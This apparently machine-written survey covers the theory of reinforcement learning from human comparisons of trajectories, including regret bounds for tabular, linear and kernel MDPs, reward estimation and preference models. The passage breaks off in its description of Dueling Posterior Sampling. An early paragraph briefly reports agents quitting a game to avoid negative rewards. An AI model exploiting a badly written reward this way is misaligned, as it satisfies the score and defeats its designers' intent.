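# Reinforcement learning from comparisons of trajectories: guarantees for tabular, linear and kernel models

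## The learning problem and the three model classes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its decisions by trial and error. Usually a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives every decision a numerical score, and the learner tries to maximize its total reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead of scores. The learner acts twice, a person picks the better course of action, and the learner works out how to act well from many such choices.

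Researchers collect comparisons mainly because people give more reliable comparisons than ratings, though Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, add that a comparison is less informative. Reward functions are also hard to write. For example, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that quit a game early because doing so avoided negative rewards. The same survey traces learning from comparisons to 2011, but training large language models on human preferences has since prompted much of the theory.

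That theory has mostly covered simple environments. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) describe the results for comparisons of trajectories (complete courses of action) as "primarily limited to tabular (finite state-action) or linear settings", although Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, had already treated broader classes under a condition on their complexity. In a tabular setting, there are few enough situations and actions to list. In a linear one, the rewards and the odds of what happens next depend linearly on a known set of features. Kernel models assume roughly that similar situations behave similarly. In May 2026, Pavlovic and colleagues gave the first algorithm with sublinear regret designed specifically for them. Before that, no one had proved that a learner can succeed on such models, or that it must fail.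 The question is which steps of the older proofs depend on a finite table or a finite list of features, and what can replace them.

### Markov decision processes and value iteration

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode lasts H steps. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every state at every step.

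For example, a machine might tend a garden bed for two steps, so H = 2. The bed is dry or damp, and the machine waits or waters. The last two columns of numbers below are calculated from the first two, which are invented.

| State and action | Reward now | Chance of a damp bed next | Expected total, one step left | Expected total, two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, wait | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
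| dry, water | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.92 |
| damp, wait | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| damp, water | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.52 |

The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state to the end of the episode. Value iteration finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. With one step left, only the immediate reward matters, so the machine waits in either state, and the best values are 0.2 for a dry bed and 1 for a damp one. With two steps left, the value of each action is its immediate reward plus the average of those best values over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For a dry bed, watering gives 0 now and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 later, while waiting gives 0.2 now and 0.2 later, a total of 0.4. So the machine should water a dry bed at the first step, although it should wait at the last.

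Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, write this rule in its general form, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

Q is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, s′ is the random next state, and the V on the right is for the next step. V is zero after the last step.

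The recursion works because the total reward is a sum over steps. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows scores that depend on the whole trajectory. The best policy may then have to depend on what happened earlier in the episode, and plain value iteration over states no longer finds it.

### The comparison protocol

Value iteration needs the rewards and the transition probabilities, and the learner starts with neither. It gathers evidence in rounds, and each round goes like this:

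1. The learner chooses two policies, using whatever it has gathered so far.
2. It runs each policy for one full episode, usually from the same starting state, and records the two trajectories.
3. A person compares the trajectories and returns one bit, which names the better one.
4. The learner updates its estimates of the rewards and of the transition probabilities.

The answer in step 3 is noisy. Most of this literature assumes the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is the logistic function of the first's total reward minus the second's. Suppose that under one policy the machine waters a dry bed, the bed turns damp, and the machine then waits, for a total reward of 1. Under the other policy, the machine waits twice over a dry bed, for a total reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.6, so the better trajectory is preferred with a probability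 of only about 0.65.

Each round gives the learner much more data about the transitions than about the rewards. It observes every change of state in two full episodes, but it gets at most one bit about the rewards, and that bit doesn't identify which step made the difference. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives algorithms that save people's time by asking for a comparison only when the learner is unsure enough of the answer, so some rounds provide no feedback about the rewards.

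### Regret and how papers count it

Regret is the total shortfall in expected reward of the policies the learner plays while learning, compared with the best policy. It counts both policies in every round, since the learner runs both. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, in which case the average shortfall tends to zero. If regret equals √T, for instance, the average shortfall is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Vakili (2024), in *Open Problem*, notes that algorithms with sublinear regret are often called "no-regret". The name can mislead newcomers, since the total may still grow without limit.

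The exact sum differs from paper to paper. Suppose the garden machine starts from a dry bed and runs the best policy, worth 0.92, against the policy of always waiting, worth 0.4. The shortfalls are 0 and 0.52. Wu and Sun add the two shortfalls, while Pacchiano and colleagues and Pavlovic and colleagues take half the sum. Chen and colleagues use win probability instead of reward, measuring how far the best policy's chance of winning a comparison is above one half; under the logistic rule that chance is about 0.63 here. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the two shortfalls, but they use T for the number of single steps in the environment, so T steps make only T/(2H) rounds.

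| Work | What this round adds to regret | What the paper counts |
|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and colleagues | 0.52 | T steps |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | 0.26 | T rounds |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.13 | K rounds |
| Wu and Sun | 0.52 | T rounds |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | 0.26 | K rounds |

The choice between defining regret with rewards and defining it with preference probabilities hardly affects whether regret is sublinear. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, for features and weights of norm at most 1, their reward-based regret is between 2 and about 7.4 times their preference-based regret. Confusing steps with rounds matters more, because it changes the power of H. Jin and colleagues, whose learner observes rewards, prove regret of order √(d³H³T) for d features, with T in steps. The same bound is √(d³H⁴T) when T counts episodes. Vakili quotes the first expression but uses T for episodes,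 and a reader who compares bounds across papers can easily lose a factor of √H this way.

### Kinds of guarantee

A sublinear regret guarantee can be finite-time, bounding the regret after any given number of rounds, or asymptotic, describing only what happens eventually. Novoseller and colleagues proved the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, and it is asymptotic. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, object that the amount of experience needed before it applies could be exponential in the episode length H. Even for moderately long episodes, that could be more experience than any realistic experiment provides.

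A worst-case regret bound holds for every MDP in the class, while a Bayesian bound holds on average over MDPs assumed to be drawn from a prior distribution. Regret can therefore be large on MDPs that are rare under the prior, even when the Bayesian bound is small. A worst-case bound on expected regret implies a Bayesian one, since an average cannot exceed a maximum, but the converse does not hold. Wu and Sun prove a worst-case bound for linear models and only a Bayesian bound for richer model classes.

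Some work does not measure regret and only requires the learner to output one good policy at the end. Xu and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of this policy is within ε of the best. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. They count environment steps and comparisons separately, since comparisons take human effort and are often harder to obtain. The guarantee does not limit how badly the learner performs during the search. If every round starts in the same state, a regret guarantee is easy to convert into one for a single policy. The learner draws one of its played policies at random, and that policy's expected shortfall is the average regret per policy.

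None of these guarantees bounds computing time. Wu and Sun point out that several earlier algorithms with sublinear worst-case regret are intractable even for tabular MDPs, because they search a set of policies that can be exponentially large.

### Tabular and linear models

The garden bed with two states and two actions is a tabular MDP. With S states and A actions, the table has SA rows, and the model assumes no relation between rows. A machine that reads moisture and temperature at 100 levels each and chooses among 10 amounts of water needs 100,000 rows, and experience with one row doesn't help it learn about neighbouring rows. Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound, for learners that observe rewards, under which worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(SA). No algorithm can avoid this growth in the tabular model, so large problems need a model with more structure.

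A linear MDP supplies it through a known feature map φ, which turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers. The reward is φ(s, a)·θ for an unknown vector θ, and the probability of moving to s′ is φ(s, a)·μ(s′) for unknown weights μ(s′). For example, suppose the moisture of the garden bed can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many states and no finite table can list them. An agronomist names three typical conditions (parched, healthy and waterlogged), so d is 3, and gives each pair of moisture and action three weights that add up to 1, such as 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the unknown rewards of the three conditions are 0, 1 and 0.3, the reward of a pair with these weights is 0.73. The next moisture level is distributed as a mixture of three unknown distributions, with the same weights.

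The property that makes linear MDPs tractable is that the value function of every policy is linear in the same features. Substituting the two assumptions into the Bellman equation for a fixed policy gives

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ + ∫ V(s′) φ(s, a)·μ(ds′) = φ(s, a)·w, where w = θ + ∫ V(s′) μ(ds′).

The learner therefore needs to estimate only the d numbers in w for each step of the episode, not μ itself, which may contain infinitely many unknowns.

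Tabular MDPs are a special case. Each of the SA state-action pairs gets its own coordinate, and φ(s, a) is the one-hot vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Then θ lists the rewards, μ lists the transition probabilities, and d = SA. In the garden, with the rows in the order of the first table, "dry, water" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding the vectors along a trajectory counts the visits to each pair, so watering a dry bed and then waiting over a damp one gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Novoseller and colleagues describe trajectories by these visit counts, and the total reward is the inner product of the counts and the rewards.

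The weak point of the linear model is that it relies on the agronomist to supply features that capture everything relevant about a state and an action in a short vector. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) raises the question of where such features come from. The vector may also have to be long. Pavlovic and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Lee and Oh that the required dimension can grow with the number of states, which removes much of the advantage over a table.

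### Kernels and kernel MDPs

A kernel replaces the list of features with a measure of similarity. It is a symmetric function k(z, z′) of two inputs, each a state-action pair here. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With γ = 0.2 and the same amount of water, moisture levels of 0.3 and 0.4 have similarity 0.78, while 0.3 and 0.9 have practically none. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) shows how a kernel generates a space of functions. The space contains the weighted sums c₁k(·, z₁) + … + cₙk(·, zₙ), for any inputs z₁, …, zₙ, and the limits of such sums. It is called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, and each kernel has exactly one. The squared norm of a weighted sum is Σ cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ), and a kernel must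 be positive definite, meaning that this quantity is never negative.

The norm measures roughness as well as size. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) gives the rule that a function gets smoother as its norm falls. The reproducing property, f(z) = ⟨f, k(·, z)⟩, expresses the value of f at z as an inner product between f and the kernel centred at z. This implies that f(z) and f(z′) differ by at most ‖f‖ × √(2 − 2k(z, z′)) when k(z, z) = 1. For a function of norm 1 and the kernel above, the values at moisture 0.30 and 0.31 differ by at most 0.07, and those at 0.3 and 0.4 by at most 0.67. A measurement at one point therefore nearly determines the values very close to it but leaves those at distant points uncertain, whereas in a tabular model it determines nothing beyond its own row.

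The reproducing property also makes every function in the RKHS linear in the feature vector φ(z) = k(·, z), as in the linear model, except that this vector usually has infinitely many dimensions. In a kernel MDP, the reward function lies in the RKHS of a known kernel, and so does the transition density P(s′ | z) as a function of the current pair z, for each fixed next state s′. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), who study learners that observe rewards in *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the transition condition an RKHS analog of the linear MDP and bound the norms of rewards and transitions separately. Pavlovic and colleagues set both bounds to 1 and use the same reward function at every step. The same Bellman calculation as before then shows that the value function Q of any policy lies in the RKHS with norm at most H.

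The linear MDP is a kernel MDP with the linear kernel k(z, z′) = φ(z)·φ(z′), where φ is a feature map with d coordinates. A weighted sum of such kernels is Σ cᵢ φ(zᵢ)·φ(z) = w·φ(z) with w = Σ cᵢφ(zᵢ), so the RKHS contains exactly the linear functions of the features. The tabular MDP is the further special case of one-hot features, where the kernel equals 1 if the two pairs are the same and 0 otherwise, so different pairs have zero similarity.

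Richer kernels are attractive partly because one of them, the neural tangent kernel, describes how neural networks behave in the limit of infinite width. Vakili therefore places kernel models between linear and neural models in the progression of the theory. But the linear proofs rely on the dimension d being finite. When d is infinite, a regret bound proportional to a power of d gives no guarantee, even though the value functions are still linear and still have bounded norm. Kernel bounds need another measure of the problem's size, chiefly the information gain, which is the most that T observations can reveal about a function in the space. The information gain grows only with powers of log T for some kernels, and with a power of T for others.

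## What a comparison reveals about reward

In tabular, linear and kernel models, the learner must infer rewards from a person's answers. How much it can learn from an answer depends on whether the person judges a single action, a whole episode or a pair of trajectories.

### Judging actions, episodes and pairs

Papers on learning from preferences often cite an early algorithm that uses judgements of single actions. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), studied a learner that receives ordinary rewards from its environment and also a "right" or "wrong" label after some of its actions. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has collected Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels in some state, the probability that it is optimal there is

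C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one net label gives a probability of 0.8, and three give 0.98. The formula equals the logistic function of Δ × log(C/(1 − C)), so the net number of labels, Δ, takes the place of the reward difference in the BTL model. Advise also assumes that each state has one best action, so "right" labels for one action count against the others. It then multiplies the result by the probability that each action is best, which the learner estimates from the environment's rewards.

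Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man (a 5 × 5 grid) and Frogger (4 × 4). The teacher was a program with a list of the best action in every state, so the researchers could control how often labels arrived and how many were wrong. The scores below are the gain in cumulative reward over the same learner without labels, as a share of the maximum possible reward over 300 episodes. The three other methods turn labels into numerical rewards.

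| Labels | Game | Advise | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| After every action, all correct | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| After half of the actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| After half of the actions, 80% correct | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 |

When the labels were less consistent, some competing methods did worse than the learner without labels, while Advise did about as well as that learner or better. But Advise does not compare trajectories, and Griffith and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for it. It also relies on the environment's rewards, which a preference-based learner never receives.

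Judging a whole episode is less work for the teacher. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that observes only the total reward of each episode. Each total gives a linear equation in the unknown rewards. Suppose there are three state-action pairs, H = 3, and three episodes with visit counts (3, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). If the totals are 2.4, 2.1 and 0.7, the rewards must be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Real totals are noisy, so Efroni and colleagues fit the rewards by least squares with a small penalty on large values.

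For tabular MDPs with known transitions, they prove regret of order SAH√T, ignoring logarithms, for an algorithm that is computationally hard to run. A tractable version, which draws its reward estimate at random from a distribution around the fitted one, has regret of order (SA)^(3/2) H√T. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extends the setting to linear MDPs, with regret of order √(d⁵H⁷T). This is d × H^(3/2) times the bound of Jin and colleagues for a learner that observes every reward. Both are upper bounds, so the ratio does not prove that learning from totals is that much harder.

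The teacher can also give a label instead of a number. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) proved sublinear regret for a learner that receives one "good" or "bad" label per episode. Cassel and colleagues note, however, that the algorithm is efficient only under additional assumptions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) allow several grades instead of two.

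A comparison, like a label, is a single bit. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that their model of comparisons has the same mathematical form as Chatterji's model of labels, with the difference between two trajectories in place of one trajectory. But a comparison measures a trajectory against another that the learner has to produce, rather than against the fixed standard used for a label.

### Estimating rewards from comparisons

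Let φ(τ) be the sum of the feature vectors along a trajectory τ, so that its total reward is φ(τ)·θ for the unknown reward weights θ. The BTL model then depends only on the difference x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂):

probability of preferring τ₁ = σ(x·θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The three state-action pairs above have rewards 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. A trajectory with visit counts (2, 1, 0) has total reward 2.1, and one with counts (0, 1, 2) has total reward 0.7. The difference is 1.4, so the first trajectory wins with probability 0.80. Here x = (2, 0, −2). Both trajectories visit the second pair once, so the outcome depends only on the gap between the first and third rewards and gives no information about the second.

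One answer is weak evidence about that gap, but many answers can measure it. If the first trajectory wins 80 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap g solves σ(2g) = 0.8. The solution is 0.69, close to the true gap of 0.7. For trajectories of every kind at once, the standard method is regularised maximum likelihood. Write oₜ = 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory in round t, and oₜ = 0 otherwise. The estimate maximises

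Σ [oₜ log σ(xₜ·θ) + (1 − oₜ) log(1 − σ(xₜ·θ))] − (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The sum is the log-probability of the answers, and the last term, with λ > 0, keeps the weights from growing without limit when there are few answers. With the logistic function, the expression has a single peak that standard methods find quickly. Wu and Sun allow any increasing link function, and note that some choices lose this property. At the peak the derivative is zero, so

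Σ (oₜ − σ(xₜ·θ)) xₜ = λθ.

Each answer therefore moves the weights along xₜ, in proportion to the difference between the answer and the predicted probability. If the learner starts from θ = 0 and the first trajectory wins the comparison above, the update is along (1, 0, −1), which raises the first reward and lowers the third by the same amount. A single bit about two whole trajectories thus changes the reward estimates for single steps. Novoseller and colleagues use Bayesian linear regression on the same differences, and Pavlovic and colleagues use a kernel form of logistic regression.

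To explore sensibly, the learner must also know how wrong its estimate could be. Pacchiano and colleagues summarise the past comparisons in the matrix

V = κλI + Σ xₜxₜᵀ,

which is large in directions that the comparisons have covered well. Here κ is the largest inverse slope of the link function. Their confidence set contains every θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) is at most 2κβ, where θ̂ is the estimate. This set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in well-covered directions and wide in others. After t comparisons,

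β = √λ W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + tB/(κλd))),

where W bounds the norm of θ and B bounds the norm of φ(τ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid in every round. The radius comes from three steps:

1. At the true weights, each oₜ − σ(xₜ·θ) is noise with mean zero. The noise largely cancels, and its weighted sum, together with the effect of the penalty, stays below β.
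2. The learner observes preferences, not rewards. The link function rises by at least 1/κ per unit of reward, so an error in the fitted probabilities can correspond to an error up to κ times as large in the weights.
3. The peak of the likelihood may have a norm above W. Pacchiano and colleagues replace it with the allowed vector whose predictions are closest, which at most doubles the error.

For any new pair of trajectories with difference x, the error in the predicted reward difference is then at most 2κβ√(xᵀV⁻¹x). If n earlier comparisons had the same difference x, the square root is at most 1/√n. Ignoring the slow growth of β, halving this bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

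The dimension d enters this argument only through β. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar radius, but replaces Pacchiano and colleagues' multiple of d with the logarithm of the ratio of V's determinant to its starting value. This logarithm stays finite even with infinitely many features, and its largest possible value is twice the information gain. Infinite dimension alone therefore does not rule out estimating the reward.

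### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the comparisons. Both trajectories have H steps, so both totals rise by cH and their difference stays the same. For example, rewards of (0.7, 0.4, 0) and (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) give the same answer probabilities for every pair of trajectories.

The same fact is visible in the estimator. Each trajectory's visit counts add up to H, so the entries of x always add up to zero. By the equation for the peak, the penalised estimate is a weighted sum of past differences, so its entries always add up to zero too. In the example, it can approach (0.33, 0.03, −0.37), which is the true rewards minus their average, but not the true rewards. The ellipsoid never narrows in the direction (1, 1, 1), however many answers the learner collects.

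When H is fixed, the shift changes the expected total reward of every policy by cH, so the best policy and the regret stay the same. The learner does have to be careful with optimism, though, because an upper bound on a single policy's reward would include the uncertainty in the direction (1, 1, 1), while a bound on the difference between two policies' rewards would not.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes can end early. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit, so its best policy is to leave quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, each step earns 1 point and the best policy is to stay inside. Comparisons between trajectory segments of equal length give the same results under both reward functions. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that when trajectories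 can differ in length, even infinitely many answers based on summed reward may not determine the best policy.

They prove the same for answers without noise, which is more surprising. Suppose a safe action always earns r, and a risky one earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A person who always picks the larger total reveals that r lies between 0 and 1 but not whether it exceeds one half, which determines the best action. Under the BTL model, the person sometimes picks the smaller total, and how often this happens reveals the size of the difference.

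A similar ambiguity affects the theorem of Elahi and colleagues on graded labels. Their model has one weight vector per grade, and their regret bound divides by the smallest eigenvalue of a data matrix, assuming that this eigenvalue is positive. But adding the same vector to every grade's weights changes no probability, and the matrix is zero in that direction whatever the data. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore always zero, and the bound as stated gives no guarantee. Fixing one grade's weights at zero would remove this ambiguity.

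### Choosing which trajectories to compare

Both trajectories add to regret in every round, but the comparison gives information only about the difference between their rewards. A learner that runs its best policy twice adds little regret, but if the environment is deterministic, the two trajectories are identical and the person is equally likely to choose either. Running the best policy against a very poor one adds a lot of regret, and the person's answer is almost certain in advance.

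The example can show how the information in a comparison depends on the gap between the trajectories' total rewards. Let H = 10. Both trajectories visit the second state-action pair 10 − k times. In the other k steps, one visits the first pair and the other visits the third, so their totals differ by 0.7k. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate the difference between the first and third rewards with a standard error of 0.02, according to the usual large-sample formula.

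| k | Difference in total reward | Chance that the better trajectory wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 11,300 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.94 | 2,900 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 0.996 | 10,600 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.999 | 27,500 |

A larger difference in reward helps at first, because the trajectories differ in more steps. Beyond a difference of about 3, the better trajectory wins so often that more of the answers add little information. It is therefore useful to compare the current policy with policies that differ from it but are not much worse.

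Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear MDPs compares the newest policy with the one from the previous round. The two policies usually differ while the algorithm is still revising its estimates, and both improve as it learns. This choice also simplifies the regret analysis. Each policy is used in two comparisons, first as the newest policy and then as the previous one, so the total regret is twice that of a single sequence of policies.

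### The constant κ and attempts to remove it

The last rows of the table are mild cases of the problem that κ measures. For the logistic function, the inverse slope at a reward difference z is 2 + e^z + e^(−z). This is 4 when the trajectories are equally good. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference can be as large as H, so

κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H),

which is about 150 at H = 5 and 22,028 at H = 10. At a difference of 9, a person picks the worse trajectory about once in 8,100 comparisons, and at a difference of 10 about once in 22,000. Telling the two apart takes tens of thousands of answers.

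Since κ multiplies the radius of the ellipsoid, it also enters the regret bounds. If regret is proportional to κ√T, the number of rounds needed to reach a given average shortfall is proportional to κ². Raising H from 5 to 10 then multiplies that number by about 21,000, ignoring any other effect of longer episodes.

κ grows exponentially with the range of total reward, not with the number of steps as such. If totals always lie between 0 and 1, κ is only about 5. Wu and Sun also mention a linear link function, (z + 1)/2, for which κ is 2. But a small κ is an assumption about how people compare trajectories. With totals between 0 and 1 and the logistic link function, people would prefer even the best possible trajectory to the worst only 73% of the time.

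For labels, the exponential factor is unavoidable. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each episode into m equal segments and give the learner a good-or-bad label for each. With rewards between −r and r, their regret bound contains the factor e^(Hr/(2m)). They also prove that every algorithm, even one that knows the transitions, has regret with nearly the same factor on some tabular MDPs over enough episodes. Shorter segments make the factor much smaller. With H = 10 and r = 1, it falls from 148 with one label per episode to 2.7 with one label every two steps.

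This lower bound does not cover comparisons, and there is reason to expect them to do better. If every sensible policy is far above the fixed standard, nearly every label is "good". A learner that makes comparisons can choose an opponent of similar quality, which keeps the difference in reward near zero, where the logistic curve is steepest.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result based on this idea. It studies a language model that answers prompts while a person compares pairs of responses. Each response counts as one decision, so there are no transitions to learn. Earlier bounds in this setting grew exponentially with R_max, the range of the reward, and Xie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this might be unavoidable.

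Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R_max stages. Each stage fixes an opponent and looks for a policy that beats it as often as possible. That policy becomes the next opponent. When the opponent's reward is far below the best policy's, a stage improves on it by at least a constant amount. To turn win rates back into rewards, the proof uses a bound that avoids dividing by a tiny slope: if a response is at most 1 unit of reward better than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability. The algorithm needs on the order of dR_max⁷/ε² comparisons, times logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best policy.

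An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fits this explanation. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained the model with a standard preference method and varied only the opponent. When the opponent was always the initial model, the trained model's win rate against the initial model rose from 87% to 89% between the second and third iterations, and the distribution of rewards barely changed. When both responses came from the current model, the win rate rose from 87% to 91%, and the distribution changed more.

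The theorem's bound is an improvement only when R_max is large. Ignoring other factors, R_max⁷ is 10 million and κ² is about 485 million at R_max = 10, but at R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000 and κ² is about 23,000. The theorem also assumes that the preference probability itself is linear in known features, rather than a logistic function of a linear reward. An appendix extends the theorem to more general classes.

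Chen, Chen and colleagues leave open the extension to MDPs with several steps. One obstacle is that random transitions can give two runs of the same policy very different total rewards, so a good opponent does not guarantee a close comparison. Even for single decisions, some analyses still contain the exponential. The radius of Zhang and colleagues, published in May 2026, divides by the smallest slope of the logistic function, which falls exponentially with the allowed size of the weights. In their experiments, they replace the theoretical radius with one scaled to typical past values.

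### Whether people compare total reward

All of these results assume that people compare total reward. Knox and colleagues challenge this assumption for segments, short stretches of behaviour cut from longer episodes. In one of their examples, the first segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

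Their alternative is that people judge how much value the decisions in a segment gave away:

lost value = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where V* and Q* are the values under the best policy. The chance of preferring a segment is the logistic function of the other segment's lost value minus its own. (Knox and colleagues call this quantity regret, but it describes one stretch of behaviour and not the learner's record over T rounds.) They collected human preferences in a grid world with deterministic transitions. Lost value predicted the choices better than summed reward did, and it led to policies that fitted the people's preferences better. One task of this kind is limited evidence, and the model assumes that people can recognise the best decision when they see it.

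Most of the objection no longer applies when people compare whole trajectories. If transitions are deterministic, the sum in the formula telescopes to V*(start) minus the trajectory's total reward, because no reward remains to be earned at the end. Two trajectories with the same start then differ in lost value by the difference in their total rewards, so the two models agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories instead of segments partly for this reason.

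With random transitions, the models can disagree because of luck. In the garden from the previous section, suppose the machine starts with a dry bed and two steps. In the first trajectory, it waters, the bed stays dry, and it then waits, for a total of 0.2. In the second, it waits twice, for a total of 0.4. A person who compares totals prefers the first trajectory with probability 0.45. But watering was the right decision, and waiting at the first step lost 0.92 − 0.4 = 0.52 in value, so a person who compares lost value prefers the first with probability 0.63. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and interface design affect which they judge.

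*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge decisions but the learner wrongly fits a summed reward to their answers. For whole episodes of fixed length, this mistake need not change the best policy. The effects of luck average out, so a policy's expected lost value is V*(start) minus its expected total reward. Minimising lost value is therefore the same as maximising reward, and the learner's regret is the same under either measure.

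The learner's model may not be able to represent lost value. Waiting over a dry bed loses 0.52 with two steps left and nothing with one step left, so no single number for that state-action pair fits both. Using a separate model for each step removes this conflict, but V*(s) still involves a maximum over actions and need not be linear in the features. The guarantees for linear and kernel models do not cover this case.

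Later models also assume that people look ahead, but make weaker assumptions about them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) assumes that people add the value of the last state to the reward so far. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) argue that people may not know the best policy. They assume instead that people estimate, with some error, how well the policy they are watching will do from then on. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar argument to unfinished reasoning by language models. No future reward remains at the end of an episode, so the models in *Means as Ends* and *SP3O* reduce to total reward there, apart from any error in the person's estimate.

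Comparing whole trajectories is tiring when they are long. Assmus and colleagues show that the best segment length balances two errors. Comparisons of short segments depend heavily on the person's guess about the future, while long segments allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. In simulated robot control, with answers generated from the true reward, the best length grew with the amount of behaviour the evaluator could view.

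The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models in which a few critical moments count for more than the rest. If a moment's weight depends on what else happened in the episode, the score of even a whole trajectory is not a sum of fixed per-step rewards. Comparisons can still reveal such a score if it is linear in known features of the whole trajectory, but, as noted earlier, plain value iteration then no longer finds the best policy.

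## Posterior sampling in finite MDPs

A learner that has estimated the rewards and transitions still has to decide what to try next. Many algorithms with guarantees are optimistic, meaning they assume the best about states and actions they have rarely seen, which leads the learner to try them. Posterior sampling instead keeps a probability distribution over possible MDPs, draws one at random, and follows the policy that would be best if that MDP were the true one. The draws vary while the learner is unsure, which makes it explore, and they become more similar as evidence accumulates, until it settles on one policy.

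Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed this method for tabular learners that observe rewards. Their algorithm, PSRL, has Bayesian regret of order HS√(A × steps), up to logarithmic factors, and in their simulations it clearly beat existing algorithms with similar bounds. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) improves the bound by a factor of √S. Novoseller and colleagues adapted the method to comparisons of trajectories as Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS).

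### How Dueling Posterior Sampling works

Each round of DPS has four steps:

1. The learner draws transition probabilities and rewards from its current beliefs. Value iteration on this draw gives the first policy.
2. It makes a second, independent draw from the same beliefs, which gives the second policy.
3. It runs each policy for one episode and receives one comparison.
4. It updates its beliefs about the transitions and the rewards.

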